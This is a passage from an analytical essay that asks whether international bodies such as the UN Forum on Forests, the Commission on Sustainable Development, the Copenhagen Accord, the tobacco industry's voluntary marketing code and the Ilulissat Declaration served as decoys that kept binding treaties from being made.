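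That is a bit too harsh. The resolution, most of which FAO (2001) reprinted for its members, contains six functions besides this clause. The forum was to promote the panel's roughly 140 proposals and those of its successor, help raise money, coordinate other organisations, encourage cooperation, strengthen political commitment, and provide a place for "continued policy development and dialogue". It was also to monitor progress through reports from governments and consider future action on that basis. Every UN member could take part and vote, so the founding text did not require consensus.

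Most of these verbs commit the forum to very little, since a body can "foster" or "enhance" cooperation for decades without deciding anything. The resolution did not provide for inspections or allow the forum to bind states or collect contributions from governments. But monitoring and policy development involve more than circulating reports. A future session could use them to adopt targets or an instrument if enough governments wanted one, so "excludes making policy" slightly overstates what the resolution did. "Gives it no means of making anyone carry out policy" would be accurate.

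### Who wanted the forum to be weak

The public record contains some good evidence that treaty opponents wanted the forum as a substitute for a treaty. Earth Negotiations Bulletin summarised their position as a new forest forum and no legally binding instrument. When delegates discussed the proposed council, the G-77/China said it preferred a body for developing policy and coordinating implementation over one for "mobilizing political support for a convention". Delegations rarely state in plenary that they do not want a new body to help bring about a treaty.

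Even so, some opponents gave other reasons. New Zealand argued that treaty negotiations would get in the way of practical action. Brazil said there was too little agreement and knowledge to begin. Either reason could have been a pretext or a sincere opinion.

According to Dimitrov, treaty supporters also worked to strip the forum of powers, because they feared that a capable forum would make a treaty look unnecessary. Opponents could ask what a convention would add to a forum that already set policy, distributed money and checked results. Supporters therefore had a reason to prefer a visibly inadequate forum. This fits what they did in New York, where some of them rejected any reference to a forum unless the text also mentioned a treaty, and several complained that a forum would not bring action.

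Whether this strategy was clever depends on the audience, because a worthless substitute stops a campaign only if people overrate it. People who read the weak forum's mandate would have kept demanding a treaty. But treaty supporters were also helping to build the decoy they feared, since the forum could mislead anyone who noticed only that the UN now had a permanent body for forests.

The forum lacked some powers for reasons unrelated to either strategy. Developing countries repeatedly asked for a global forest fund. Developed countries had little new money to offer and did not want to put it in a central fund, so the delegates recorded that they had discussed the idea without reaching consensus. A finance ministry that refuses to pay for a forum is not necessarily trying to prevent a forest treaty, though the forum ends up with just as little money.

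Many environmental groups opposed the treaty, though they might have been expected to side with Canada in supporting it. Some feared that a convention negotiated by timber exporters would give official approval to bad forestry. Indigenous peoples' organisations feared that it would further restrict their rights to the forests they live in. Tony Juniper of Friends of the Earth in effect called the treaty itself a decoy when he accused the EU, in Down To Earth's *High drama*, of wanting "a piece of paper to show off to the populations at home".

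The forum did not appeal to these groups either. The Global Forest Policy Project, a campaign group, discouraged governments from setting up another discussion body like the one just ending. Friends of the Earth International wanted better use of existing agreements. By 2000 campaigners had sat through five years of forest dialogue under two names and submitted more than 100 proposals on the causes of deforestation, one of which survived.

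Dimitrov warned that motives are hard to prove. His interviews and his presence at the talks make it likely that some opponents, above all the United States, saw the forum as a way to avoid a treaty. This is enough to call the forum a decoy on the definition used here, but not to say that "governments" designed it as one, because dozens of states supported a permanent forum, and the African ministers and the EU had other reasons for doing so. Dimitrov also attributes the forum to a norm that keeps states from abandoning failed initiatives, which explains the breadth of support better than a plan to block a treaty does.

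### Is the forum still empty?

The five-year clause did lead to some activity. The UN Forum on Forests' *Programme of Work 2000-2005* included the question of a legal framework. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2004) reported that the forum did not settle the terms of reference for an expert group on the subject until its third session, in 2003, a task left over from the year before. ECOSOC (2003) then scheduled the group to meet from 6 to 10 September 2004. The UN Forum on Forests (2005) gave the question its own agenda item in the report on its fifth session.

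That session was a fiasco. Ministers felt underused and began to leave early, and the planned ministerial declaration fell through. On the second-last evening the chairman presented a new draft that was still entirely in brackets. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *The Future IAF* said that delegates had "bitten off more than they could chew". (IAF stands for International Arrangement on Forests, the official name for the forum and its partner organisations.) Delegates did provisionally agree on a few global goals.

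In February 2006 the forum agreed on four goals: to reverse the loss of forest cover, increase the benefits of forests, expand protected and sustainably managed areas, and raise more money. It asked its next session to adopt a non-legally binding instrument, and that session did so in April 2007. ECOSOC (2007) approved the text on 17 October, and the General Assembly adopted it afterwards. Seven years after the promise to consider a legal framework, the forum thus had a document with "non-legally binding" in its title. In a draft resolution on its own record, the UN Forum on Forests (2015) singled out the instrument's adoption as an achievement.

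In 2015 governments extended the arrangement to 2030 and gave a small network the job of helping countries find forest finance. A strategic plan for 2017–2030 followed, setting Global Forest Goals for countries to reach by 2030. Governments can choose whether to announce what they will contribute and whether to report on their progress.

At the May 2026 session of the forum (UNFF), the secretariat presented a new report on these goals, which described progress as too slow to meet the deadline. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *21st Session of the UNFF* (2026) gave the main figures. The world's forest area had shrunk by 40 million hectares in ten years. Sustainable forest management received 84 billion dollars in 2023 but needs 300 billion a year. Only 48 countries, about a quarter of the UN's members, had submitted a voluntary report, four fewer than in the previous round. Voluntary contributions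 to the forum's trust fund fell by 53 percent in 2025, while the UN was also cutting its regular budget.

The resolution that delegates adopted at the end of the week "invites" and "encourages" governments to act, and uses "requests" mostly for the forum's own secretariat. The EU still tried on the last morning to reopen paragraphs on "productive" forests and family farming, but gave up after eleven countries defended the draft. It then declared that the wording should set no precedent in other negotiations, which suggests it thought the text could have some influence elsewhere.

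Whether this makes the forum more than an empty institution depends on what counts as policy. A global goal with a deadline is a kind of policy, even if no state has to contribute, and the finance network has supported 39 countries since 2015. If policy must assign tasks to someone, the goals fall short, because they let every government decide that others should meet them. On balance, "empty" was a fair description of the forum in its first five years, if one ignores the looser functions in its mandate, but "weak" is a better one now.

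### Why there is still no forest treaty

Governments rejected a convention in 1992 and could not agree to start negotiating one in 1997, both before the forum existed, so it cannot have caused those failures. Dimitrov himself described the talks as already deadlocked when governments created the forum. The forum therefore prevented a treaty only if the deadlock would have ended after 2000 without it, which depends on what caused the deadlock.

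There is reason to doubt the common explanation that the talks at Rio failed over sovereignty, with Malaysia and other developing countries refusing to let outsiders decide what they did with their trees. UN forest texts show that sovereignty mattered to some states. ECOSOC (2006) was still reaffirming the "sovereign right" of states to exploit their own resources when it approved the results of the forum's sixth session. But Davenport, who used interviews and documents from the period, rejected sovereignty as the cause of the failure and offered an explanation centered on the United States. Malaysia also later supported a treaty, which it should not have done if sovereignty had been the obstacle, since the forests were still on its own territory.

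The United States also changed sides, in the opposite direction. This is hard to explain by fixed principles and suggests that governments were weighing what they would gain or lose from a treaty. Down To Earth mentioned speculation that the American timber industry feared sanctions under a convention. A study by the Norwegian research institute FNI found similar reluctance at the 2005 G8 summit, where the United States would not accept trade measures against illegal logging. Neither source shows what American negotiators were thinking in February 2000, but together they make an economic motive plausible.

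The camps disagreed about money, and the dispute was hard to resolve because each side wanted the other to go first. Several developing countries refused to consider a treaty without explicit promises of new funding. One developed country replied that its government would not release funds until there was a legal arrangement. African delegates felt that donors to the convention on desertification had made promises beforehand and not kept them, so they put little trust in another promise. Humphreys found that the organisers at Rio had already tried to construct a global bargain between North and South, using a formula from FAO. Eight years later, there was still no such bargain.

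Support for a treaty was also weaker than the list of supporters suggests. The EU opened the last session by saying that it favoured a treaty but remained open to other proposals, which suggests that it did not consider a treaty indispensable. Costa Rica thought a treaty necessary in the long run but admitted that political backing for one was lacking. Reischl studied the EU's role in the UN forest talks and found that its influence varied by sub-issue. Supporters also wanted different treaties. Some hoped for better forest management, others for new funds, and others for protection from competitors in the timber trade.

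These explanations overlap and cannot be neatly separated in this case, but none of them relies on the forum. The largest economies disagreed, the poorer countries did not trust the offers of money, and the supporters were half-hearted. Under Drezner's theory of sham standards, from the previous section, a disagreement between the United States and the EU would have been enough by itself to prevent effective rules.

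Another problem with the idea that the forum relieved public pressure is that there was little pressure to relieve. Environmental groups would normally have organised it, but many of them did not want the treaty. If governments had gone home in 2000 with nothing, some campaigners would have been glad that the convention had failed.

The forum may have delayed a serious attempt at a treaty by five to seven years, but it is less likely that it prevented a successful one. The agreement of February 2000 left the question of a treaty to the forum, to be taken up within five years. During those years, anyone who asked for negotiations could be told to wait for the forum's assessment. Supporters could have tried to write a treaty among themselves in the meantime, but it would have left out the United States and Brazil, two of the countries with the most forest. When the date arrived, countries'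 positions were still too far apart, and the forum turned to a voluntary instrument.

States could still make forest agreements in this period. In January 2006 they concluded a third International Tropical Timber Agreement, and governments worked on illegal logging through regional processes outside the forum. Much of the later work on forest governance deals with such partial arrangements, including certification schemes and labels for timber. People who think the main problems of forestry are poverty, weak administration and lack of money see these arrangements as a sensible response and the fixation on a convention as the mistake. They may be right, although the 2026 figures on forest loss and finance offer little evidence that the voluntary approach works.

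Some demand for something stronger remains. The forum's mandate comes up for a final review in 2030. When delegates first discussed it in May 2026, Malaysia recommended an enhanced framework similar to those of the conventions on biodiversity and climate change, both of which are treaties.

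## The same method on two other cases: sustainable development and the Copenhagen Accord

Dimitrov has described two other products of UN diplomacy as empty. One is a commission on sustainable development that met for twenty years. The other is the Copenhagen Accord, a text of a few pages that a small group of world leaders agreed on at the end of a climate summit. The label fits the commission fairly well and the Accord much less well, although it is hard to name a treaty that the commission could have prevented.

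### The Commission on Sustainable Development

The 1992 Rio summit produced Agenda 21, a long voluntary plan for combining economic development with environmental protection. To follow it up, governments created a Commission on Sustainable Development (CSD), whose 53 elected member states would meet for two or three weeks a year. Its founding text, the UN General Assembly's *Institutional arrangements to follow up the United Nations Conference on Environment and Development* (1992), gave it no power to adopt binding rules or distribute money. It could make recommendations to ECOSOC, which would pass them on to the General Assembly.

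The text uses weaker verbs for what governments did at home than for UN agencies and foreign aid. The CSD was to "monitor" the work of UN agencies and "review and monitor regularly" rich countries' progress toward spending 0.7 percent of their national product on aid. But it was only to "consider information provided by Governments" about what they did at home and any other issues they found relevant. The CSD could invite governments to report, but they did not have to.

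Developing countries did the most to keep the CSD weak. The European Community wanted part of each session set aside for national implementation. Many G-77 members and China refused, partly because they feared that the CSD would use this time to monitor their compliance. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, delegates argued longer over how to organise the sessions than over any other part of the resolution. Many G-77 members also did not want the CSD to recommend new legal instruments, a function that most developed countries considered very important. The compromise allowed it to recommend "new cooperative arrangements", which could mean a treaty or almost anything else. In the UN General Assembly debate, however, South Korea called for a "sufficiently empowered" body and for targets and schedules instead of speeches.

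Developed countries were little more willing to be monitored. When the G-77 proposed a paragraph asking the CSD to monitor finance and the transfer of technology to poorer countries, many developed countries thought it unnecessary and accepted it on condition that it did not go beyond Agenda 21. Each camp wanted the CSD to check the other's promises, which is enough to explain the weak mandate even if nobody wanted a decoy.

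It is also unclear what treaty the CSD would have been a decoy for. Governments were not close to a general treaty on sustainable development in 1992, and the subjects on which many of them did want treaties had their own negotiations. While the CSD was meeting, states concluded the Kyoto Protocol and conventions on hazardous chemicals and persistent pollutants. The G-77's objection to recommending legal instruments suggests that some states wanted to keep the CSD from advancing treaties, which is different from wanting to offer it in place of one.

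Dimitrov illustrated the CSD's output with a draft decision from 2008 in which the commission only took note of its own session. The example is slightly unfair because 2008 was a review year. From 2003 the CSD worked in two-year cycles, reviewing a group of subjects in the first year and negotiating policy in the second. The negotiating years are better evidence. The sessions of 2007, on energy and climate, and 2011, on waste, chemicals and transport, ended without an agreed text. The 2009 session agreed on a text about farming, land and drought, but it was not binding.

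Defenders of the CSD point to its role in setting the agenda and its openness. According to IISD, which publishes the Bulletin, participants at its last session in 2013 all agreed that its main contributions included involving groups outside government and setting the agenda on sustainable development. They may have been generous because the CSD was ending and many of them had given years to it. But governments also wanted to keep its openness. When they decided in 2012 to replace the CSD, they specified that the new body should build on its "inclusive participation modalities", according to a United Nations list of the summit's decisions. Campaigners who were shut out of the working groups in most treaty talks had reason to value a body that let them in, even though it decided little.

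### A forum that steers other bodies

The replacement could have been stronger. Before the Rio+20 summit of 2012, Switzerland proposed a Sustainable Development Council. Abbott and Bernstein (2015) describe in *The High-Level Political Forum on Sustainable Development* how the proposal lost support. The United States, Japan, Russia, China and Canada dampened enthusiasm for an autonomous council. Mexico and other developing countries wanted reform but opposed any body outside ECOSOC, while France, Germany and Kenya concentrated on strengthening the UN's environment programme. Late in the talks, the G-77/China proposed a "forum" in which developing countries would have a majority. This attracted governments that did not want to create or fund an independent institution. A proposed council had also become a forum in the forest talks.

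The High-Level Political Forum (HLPF) first met in September 2013. All UN members belong to it. Ministers meet every year under ECOSOC, and heads of government every four years under the General Assembly. It can adopt political declarations, but Abbott and Bernstein found that it has no authority to adopt conventions or even formal recommendations, so on paper it is weaker than the CSD. Its reviews of national progress are voluntary, and the governments under review lead them. In 2014 the G-77/China tested whether the forum could take decisions by proposing one about a planned report. Delegates disagreed over the content, and the G-77/China withdrew the proposal without settling the question.

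Abbott and Bernstein nevertheless think such a body can be useful through what they call orchestration. An orchestrator governs indirectly, by finding organisations that share its aims and have the staff, money or expertise it lacks, then supporting and guiding them. The treaty on trade in endangered species, for example, relies on TRAFFIC, a network of environmental groups, to monitor compliance. The HLPF could likewise set an agenda for development banks and UN agencies, endorse partnerships that perform well, and bring together organisations that contradict each other. It can neither command nor pay these organisations, so it depends on their goodwill and its own standing.

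Abbott and Bernstein also argue that states intended this and gave the forum "(just) enough authority and resources to orchestrate". They think it unlikely that governments cynically designed the forum to fail, because it has a high political profile and was expected to play a role in the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. But a high profile would suit a decoy just as well. They admit that they have no evidence of negotiators using the word "orchestration". They infer the intention from what the mandate asks for and from the powers that are missing, and a critic could infer an intention to deceive from the same missing powers. The bargaining they describe suggests instead that governments could not agree on what to build and settled for the least demanding option.

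Bernstein took part in UN meetings on the forum's design and wrote a consultant's report on its functions, so he knows the case well but may have had some stake in its success. His article appeared before the new reviews began, and it already noted that ECOSOC's leadership largely dictated the forum's agenda and that some developing states would resist stronger reviews.

By 2025 nearly every UN member had presented a voluntary national review to the HLPF, compared with the 48 that reported to the forest forum in its latest round. Because governments write these reviews about themselves, the reviews are weak evidence that the HLPF changed what governments do, but somewhat better evidence that it has the standing an orchestrator would need.

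### How the Copenhagen Accord came about

Kyoto's first targets were due to expire in 2012, and governments had set the December 2009 Copenhagen summit as the deadline for agreeing on what would follow. Dimitrov, by then in the EU delegation, reports that negotiators privately gave up on a treaty at the last preparatory meeting, in Barcelona that November, while the public still expected one. On The Ecopolitics Podcast he recalled the excitement of having 119 kings, presidents and prime ministers in one building, though states had already agreed among themselves that no binding obligations would result.

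The new plan was a "comprehensive decision", which would cover the main subjects of the talks but would not be a treaty. But the working groups' drafts were still full of disputed wording when the leaders arrived, so a group of just under thirty governments wrote a much shorter text instead. The group included the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa, as well as the Maldives, Lesotho and Sudan.

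Most countries saw the Accord only at the end. In a closing session that ran through the night, Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Tuvalu and Venezuela rejected it, as did Sudan, even though it had been in the small group that produced the text. Some objected to how the group had produced it and some to its content. The conference needed consensus to adopt the Accord, so it only "took note" of it.

Dimitrov also reports that one delegation would have preferred the summit to fail openly, because it thought failure would raise the pressure on governments. This is valuable evidence because it shows a participant reasoning about decoys during the talks, rather than a scholar doing so afterwards. But it is one delegation's forecast, and most other governments that wanted a strong treaty, including the EU's members, accepted the Accord.

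### What survived of the Accord

Dimitrov puts the Accord in the same category as the forest forum and thinks governments used it to hide a failure. That motive is plausible, because governments that had given up on the treaty a month earlier badly needed something to announce. No treaty was still within reach that year for anyone to block.

He also said that such agreements contain no policy "whatsoever", which is wrong about the Accord. It created no legal duties, but it contained a temperature limit, a procedure for national pledges, and funding amounts with dates, all of which later agreements took up.

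| | Copenhagen Accord (2009) | Cancún decisions (2010) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Warming below 2°C | Below 2°C, now adopted by the conference, with a later review of 1.5°C | Well below 2°C, with efforts towards 1.5°C |
| National pledges | Targets for 2020 from developed countries, actions from developing ones | The same pledges, with more detailed reporting | A legal duty on every party to prepare a plan and submit a new one every five years |
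| Finance | 30 billion dollars over 2010–2012, 100 billion a year by 2020, and a proposed fund | The same sums, and the creation of the Green Climate Fund | A duty on developed countries to provide finance; a separate decision extended the 100 billion goal to 2025 |

On the podcast, Dimitrov called the Cancún texts "very substantive". This weakens his claim that the Accord was empty, because a good part of the texts' substance came from it. He could fairly reply that Cancún added new bodies for adaptation and technology, and that the conference formally adopted its decisions. But even then, the Accord looks more like a rough draft of a substantive agreement than an empty agreement.

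In the 2023 essay *COP27*, Jacques wrote that rich countries had never honoured their promise of 100 billion dollars a year. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, later calculated that these countries first reached that sum in 2022, two years late.

### Failed decoy or first step?

Dimitrov argues that the talks progressed after 2009 because the decoy failed. Six governments had publicly rejected the Accord and much of the press had called the summit a fiasco, so leaders could not pretend to have dealt with climate change and had to keep negotiating. Others saw the Accord as a first step from the beginning. Two days after the summit closed, Dadush, Eidelman and Smith (2009), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, called it "a step forward". In this view, leaders settled some of the hardest disputes in Copenhagen, and Cancún formalized their bargain.

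If open failure had kept the talks alive, pressure on governments should have risen in 2010. Instead, press coverage of climate change fell sharply, though the recession probably contributed. Dimitrov's explanation also leaves unclear why negotiators would keep so much of a discredited text, which the first-step reading explains more easily.

The climate talks might have continued in any case. The 1992 climate convention provides for yearly conferences of its members, and in Copenhagen they also extended the mandate of the group negotiating a long-term agreement. The forest negotiators had no such convention, so when their talks ended without a treaty, the new forum was the main place where the subject could be raised again. This may be the biggest difference between the two cases.

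The Accord was a small first step. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reported soon afterwards that the consultancy Ecofys expected the pledges made so far to lead to 3.5°C of warming, not the agreed 2°C. Some advocacy groups thought the Accord would help shift American domestic politics, but the US Senate gave up on its climate bill in July 2010.

The Accord did not prevent a climate treaty, since governments concluded one six years later. But it may have made another treaty like Kyoto, under which developed countries had negotiated binding limits on their emissions, less likely. The Accord let every country write its own pledge, and once the largest emitters had done that, it would have been difficult to return to negotiated limits. However, the United States had never ratified Kyoto, which set no limits for China or India, and none of the three was willing to accept binding limits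 in 2009. A stronger treaty would probably have had to do without them.

### Is the Paris Agreement empty?

The Paris Agreement kept the system of national pledges, so it drew the same charge of emptiness. Jacques calls it "an empty institution, par excellence". He argues that negotiators designed it to accommodate even the most reluctant state, because each country decides what to cut and breaks no rule if it misses its own target. Each new plan must be a "progression" on the last, but the slightest improvement would satisfy that wording. He would have preferred a clause that specified a percentage, and cites as a model the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose binding limits grew steadily stricter.

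Dimitrov does not think Paris is clearly empty. He values the same clause, and said on the podcast that the EU had fought hard for it. He and Jacques agree on nearly all the facts but disagree about whether a duty to make policy is itself policy. Under the definition of an empty institution used here, such a duty counts as policy, so Paris is not empty.

In an advisory opinion in July 2025, the International Court of Justice read the treaty more strictly than Jacques does. It found that governments have only limited discretion over what goes into their plans, which must reflect their highest possible ambition, and that governments must make their best efforts to carry out those plans. The opinion does not bind states, but it makes a token improvement harder to defend as compliance.

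The results are compatible with both views. Jacques cited a 2022 UN assessment that found the pledges of the time would lead to 2.5°C of warming by the end of the century and 2030 emissions 10.6 percent above 2010 levels. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* estimated 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments carry out all their plans, and 2.8°C if they only continue their current policies. These estimates are well below the 3.5°C that Ecofys calculated from the first pledges, although the methods differ and much of the improvement is due to cheap solar power. In January 2026 the United States left the agreement for the second time. Jacques had warned that other countries could not rely on it to stay under another Republican president.

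Jacques has a better candidate for a decoy in the talks on "loss and damage", the harm from climate change to which people cannot adapt. Developing countries wanted money for it, but in 2013 governments instead created the Warsaw International Mechanism, whose tasks included "enhancing knowledge" and "strengthening dialogue" but which had no funds to pay for losses. Jacques thinks it made the issue look settled while avoiding the question of finance. If so, it did not convince developing countries, which kept asking for money. At the 2022 conference the EU gave way at the last minute and governments agreed to create a fund. The mechanism may have helped rich countries delay, but the governments demanding money had suffered the losses themselves and knew that nobody had paid them.

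## Documents that show intent: tobacco, multinational companies and the Arctic

Much of what scholars know about motives in the forest and climate talks comes from people who attended them. Private papers can be better evidence, because people wrote them before anyone knew the outcome and did not expect outsiders to read them. Public statements are weaker evidence, since governments write them for an audience, but they record the reason a government was willing to give at the time.

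### A marketing code in place of a tobacco treaty

In the late 1990s the World Health Organization (WHO) began work on its first public health treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. Three of the largest cigarette companies, British American Tobacco (BAT), Philip Morris and Japan Tobacco International, responded with Project Cerberus. *Project Cerberus* (Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz, 2008) describes how the companies worked from 1999 to 2001 on a worldwide voluntary code, intended as an alternative to the convention. The code would concentrate on smoking by young people, and an independent body would audit it.

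Outsiders know about such plans because lawsuits in the United States made the companies' internal papers public. Weishaar, Collin and colleagues (2012), in *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, reviewed more than 4,500 of these documents and judged 1,366 of them relevant to the treaty. They found that the companies wanted voluntary measures to make them look responsible, which would improve their reputation and get them into meetings with officials. The companies also hoped to avoid strong binding laws by getting governments to accept self-regulation as effective.

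The papers also show that the companies' public positions differed from their private ones. BAT paid for two legal analyses of whether WHO had the authority to negotiate a tobacco treaty. Both acknowledged that it did, but BAT continued to question that authority. Philip Morris presented itself as broadly sympathetic to the convention while looking for outside allies who could "be more aggressive in opposing" it. Without the internal papers, a fair-minded observer might have thought both companies were sincere. Nobody has comparable papers for the governments that gave practical reasons for opposing a forest treaty, so their sincerity is much harder to judge.

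Cerberus is limited evidence about international institutions because it was a plan by firms, which, unlike states, needed nobody else's consent. The code also put some limits on marketing, so it was not strictly empty. Cerberus fits the economic models of pre-emption better than the forest case does, because negotiators were already writing the treaty and the threat of binding rules was therefore real and immediate.

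The code did not prevent a binding convention. When the companies announced their marketing standards in 2001, WHO's head, Gro Harlem Brundtland, said, "We have seen no evidence that tobacco companies are capable of self-regulation". In *Campaign Joins World Health Organization in Exposing Tobacco Industry's 'International Marketing Standards'*, Myers (2001), the president of an American campaign group, called the standards a sham "aimed at heading off real restrictions". WHO's member states unanimously adopted the convention on 21 May 2003, and it had 181 parties by January 2019 (*Where There's Smoke, There's Fire*). Guidelines under the convention now urge governments to reject non-binding agreements with the tobacco industry (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 2026).

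Weishaar and colleagues found no evidence in the available documents that voluntary measures substantially affected the international talks. The companies may have done better within individual countries. In Argentina, after lobbying by the local tobacco industry, two resolutions ruled out signing any international treaty that would regulate domestic tobacco production and consumption. Argentina signed the convention in September 2003 but had not ratified it by 2012. However, the industry used weak national regulation there, so the case provides little evidence about the voluntary code.

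The code probably failed because its audience was unlikely to overrate it. By 2001 health ministries and campaigners deeply distrusted cigarette companies. The companies also had no vote or veto in the negotiations. A government with a better reputation and a place in the negotiations might have achieved more with the same plan.

### Multinational companies: principles first, treaty later

Calls for a treaty to regulate multinational companies go back to the 1970s, according to Ruggie, the Harvard scholar who later wrote the UN's voluntary principles on the subject. Activists pressed for one most persistently, and developing countries did so on and off. In 1974 the UN created a Commission on Transnational Corporations, which set out to write a code of conduct.

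The OECD's members were home to most large multinationals. In June 1976, while the UN was still working on its code, they adopted the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which no company had a legal duty to follow. The UN talks took longer, partly because governments could not agree on whether their code should be binding, and ended in 1992 without a code.

The OECD governments may well have adopted their Guidelines to get ahead of the UN, but the order of events is poor evidence of intent. The Guidelines were part of a package in which OECD governments also promised to treat foreign investors no worse than domestic ones, which gave them a reason to act even without a rival UN code. The UN code also lost support for reasons unrelated to the Guidelines. By the 1980s, many developing countries were in debt and were trying to attract the companies they had wanted to restrain.

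The Guidelines later gained a complaints procedure that lets people ask a government office to look into a company's conduct. The office cannot order the company to do anything, but empty institutions do not normally offer a procedure that anyone can use.

The next round is better documented. In 2004 governments declined to adopt draft norms that would have placed human rights duties directly on companies. The UN then appointed Ruggie to look for something they could accept. In 2011 he submitted the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out how states should protect people from abuses by companies, how companies should avoid causing harm, and how victims should be able to obtain a remedy. The Human Rights Council, the UN's main human rights body, endorsed them that year.

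Two years later Ecuador proposed negotiating a treaty, and about 600 non-governmental organisations formed an alliance in support. The proposal came to a vote on 26 June 2014. Its mandate, unlike the forest forum's, was for a working group to "elaborate an international legally binding instrument" on the activities of transnational companies, with no steps in between. IHRB's *UN Human Rights Council Resolutions on a Business Human Rights Treaty* (2014), a research institute's briefing, noted that the resolution mentioned the Guiding Principles only once and did not specifically explain why a new treaty was needed.

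Several governments cited the Principles as their reason for opposing the draft resolution. The United Kingdom said that the Principles "offered the best way forward", according to Intellectual Property Watch's *UN Human Rights Council Adopts Resolutions on Internet, Corporate Responsibility* (2014). The United States called the resolution "a threat to the Guiding Principles" that would "unduly polarize the issue". Italy, speaking for the European Union, recommended national action plans. Industry representatives also feared that the vote could undermine efforts to put the Principles into practice, according to *Employers Reaffirm Commitment to UN Principles on Business and Human Rights* by USCIB, an American employers' association.

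India voted for the treaty. In its *Explanation of Vote by India* (2014), the Permanent Mission of India acknowledged the guidance that the UN's existing expert group on business had given to states and companies. But it also said that governments must work together to hold businesses accountable for violations, as well as encouraging them to respect human rights. India thus saw a voluntary text as compatible with a binding treaty, while the United States saw the treaty as a threat to the voluntary text.

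The proposal passed by 20 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions. Twenty is fewer than half of the Council's 47 members, but abstentions don't count towards the majority it needs. Citing the Guiding Principles did not prevent the talks from starting. Under a consensus rule, any of the 14 could have stopped the proposal, and the Principles would have looked like a very effective decoy.

The speeches show that governments found the Principles useful for preventing a treaty three years after they were written, but they don't prove that anyone wrote the Principles for that purpose. Some opponents had other objections. A serious one was that a footnote in the resolution left out purely local businesses, so a garment factory that supplied only its home market could have been as dangerous as one owned by a multinational and still fallen outside the treaty. The United States, which has stayed out of many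 human rights treaties, might have voted no even if the Principles had never existed.

A day after the vote, the Council adopted by consensus a second resolution, introduced by Argentina, Ghana, Norway and Russia, which extended the mandate of the existing expert group. According to *In Controversial Landmark Resolution, Human Rights Council Takes First Step Toward Treaty* (2014), it asked the group to consult governments on remedies for victims and to report by June 2016 on the benefits and limitations of a binding instrument. Although replacing negotiations with a study is a classic way to delay them, at least some of the resolution's supporters must have thought the two resolutions could work together. Russia had voted for the treaty the day before, and the study would have put the case for a treaty in front of every government.

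Opponents could weaken the treaty more simply by staying away. In Inter Press Service's *After Losing Vote, U.S.-EU Threaten to Undermine Treaty* (2014), a campaigner said the EU had clearly stated that it would not cooperate, and the United States pointed out that the treaty would not bind states that voted against it. In 2021, after largely ignoring the working group for seven years, the United States reportedly prepared to attend a session to propose an alternative process that it had not yet defined. Campaigners protested before the session opened.

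By 2026 the working group had held eleven annual sessions and produced several drafts but had not agreed on a treaty. The Guiding Principles helped inspire binding national laws. France in 2017 and Germany in 2021 required large companies to check their suppliers for human rights abuses, and the EU adopted a similar directive in 2024, which it has since cut back. The Principles may therefore have been both a first step toward binding national rules and an argument against an international treaty.

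### Five Arctic states see "no need" for a treaty

In August 2007 a Russian expedition planted a flag on the seabed at the North Pole. Newspapers predicted a scramble for Arctic oil, and some environmental groups and politicians called for a treaty like the one that has governed Antarctica since 1961. In May 2008, ministers and officials from the five states with coasts on the Arctic Ocean (Canada, Denmark, Norway, Russia and the United States) met in Ilulissat, Greenland, and rejected such a treaty in writing.

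The five states gave their reasons in the Arctic Ocean Conference's *The Ilulissat Declaration* (2008). They argued that the law of the sea already contains rules on the outer limits of the continental shelf (the seabed whose resources a coastal state controls), on protecting the marine environment, including ice-covered areas, and on navigation and scientific research. They called this framework "a solid foundation for responsible management" and said they remained committed to it and to settling overlapping claims in an orderly way. They therefore saw "no need to develop a new comprehensive international legal regime". The Simons Foundation's *Ilulissat and Arctic Amity* (2018) interprets the declaration as calling existing law both necessary and sufficient.

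Nunatsiaq News' *We see no need to develop new comprehensive regime* reported that the five had pledged to use the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The declaration refers only to "the law of the sea", probably because the United States has never ratified the convention, although it accepts most of its rules as customary law. The United States was therefore recommending a legal framework whose central treaty it had not joined, which weakens the claim that the existing framework was sufficient.

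The legal argument was still a good one. Unlike Antarctica, which is a continent, the Arctic is mostly an ocean between inhabited countries, and states had spent nine years negotiating rules for oceans. The argument also suited the five coastal states that made it. The law of the sea gives coastal states rights over large parts of the Arctic seabed, while the Antarctic Treaty freezes territorial claims. A new regime would have let other countries into decisions that the five preferred to make themselves.

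The invitation list suggests the same interest. Sweden, Finland and Iceland belong to the Arctic Council, the region's main forum for cooperation, but were not among the five states that adopted the declaration. Exner-Pirot (2012) contrasted the ministers' confidence in the existing framework with the view of many other stakeholders.

The declaration shows unusually clearly that states declined a treaty, but it is not evidence of a decoy. The five created no new body, and they offered mostly binding law in place of a treaty. They also did not reject all new treaties, since they promised to strengthen search and rescue and to develop new shipping measures through the International Maritime Organization. Several binding agreements followed. The eight Arctic Council states signed one on search and rescue in 2011, binding safety rules for ships in polar waters took effect in 2017, and in 2018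 the five signed an agreement with Iceland, China, Japan, South Korea and the EU to keep commercial fishing out of the central Arctic Ocean for the time being.

No treaty covering the whole region has followed. The declaration may not have prevented one, since such a treaty would have been unlikely to succeed without the five states that control the coast.

### A climate panel that bought time

Some of the officials behind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) apparently wanted delay, but the panel ended up making a treaty easier to reach. In a review of the literature, Allan wrote that the IPCC was created to "reassert governmental control" over the scientific process. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) gives the most detailed account, which is more complicated.

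In 1985 scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, agreed that the first half of the twenty-first century would bring a greater rise in temperature than any in human history. They attended as individuals, not as representatives of governments. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, had just helped bring about the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and wanted a similar treaty on the climate. He wrote to the American Secretary of State, George Shultz, to urge the United States to act.

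A board of American agencies discussed the letter in 1986 and could not agree. The White House thought the science too inconclusive to justify expensive policies. The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. Agrawala also suspected a pettier motive, because the department had been running its own climate assessment and competing with the Villach organisers for the same scientists. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department supported the idea of a convention but wanted governments to help settle the disputed science first.

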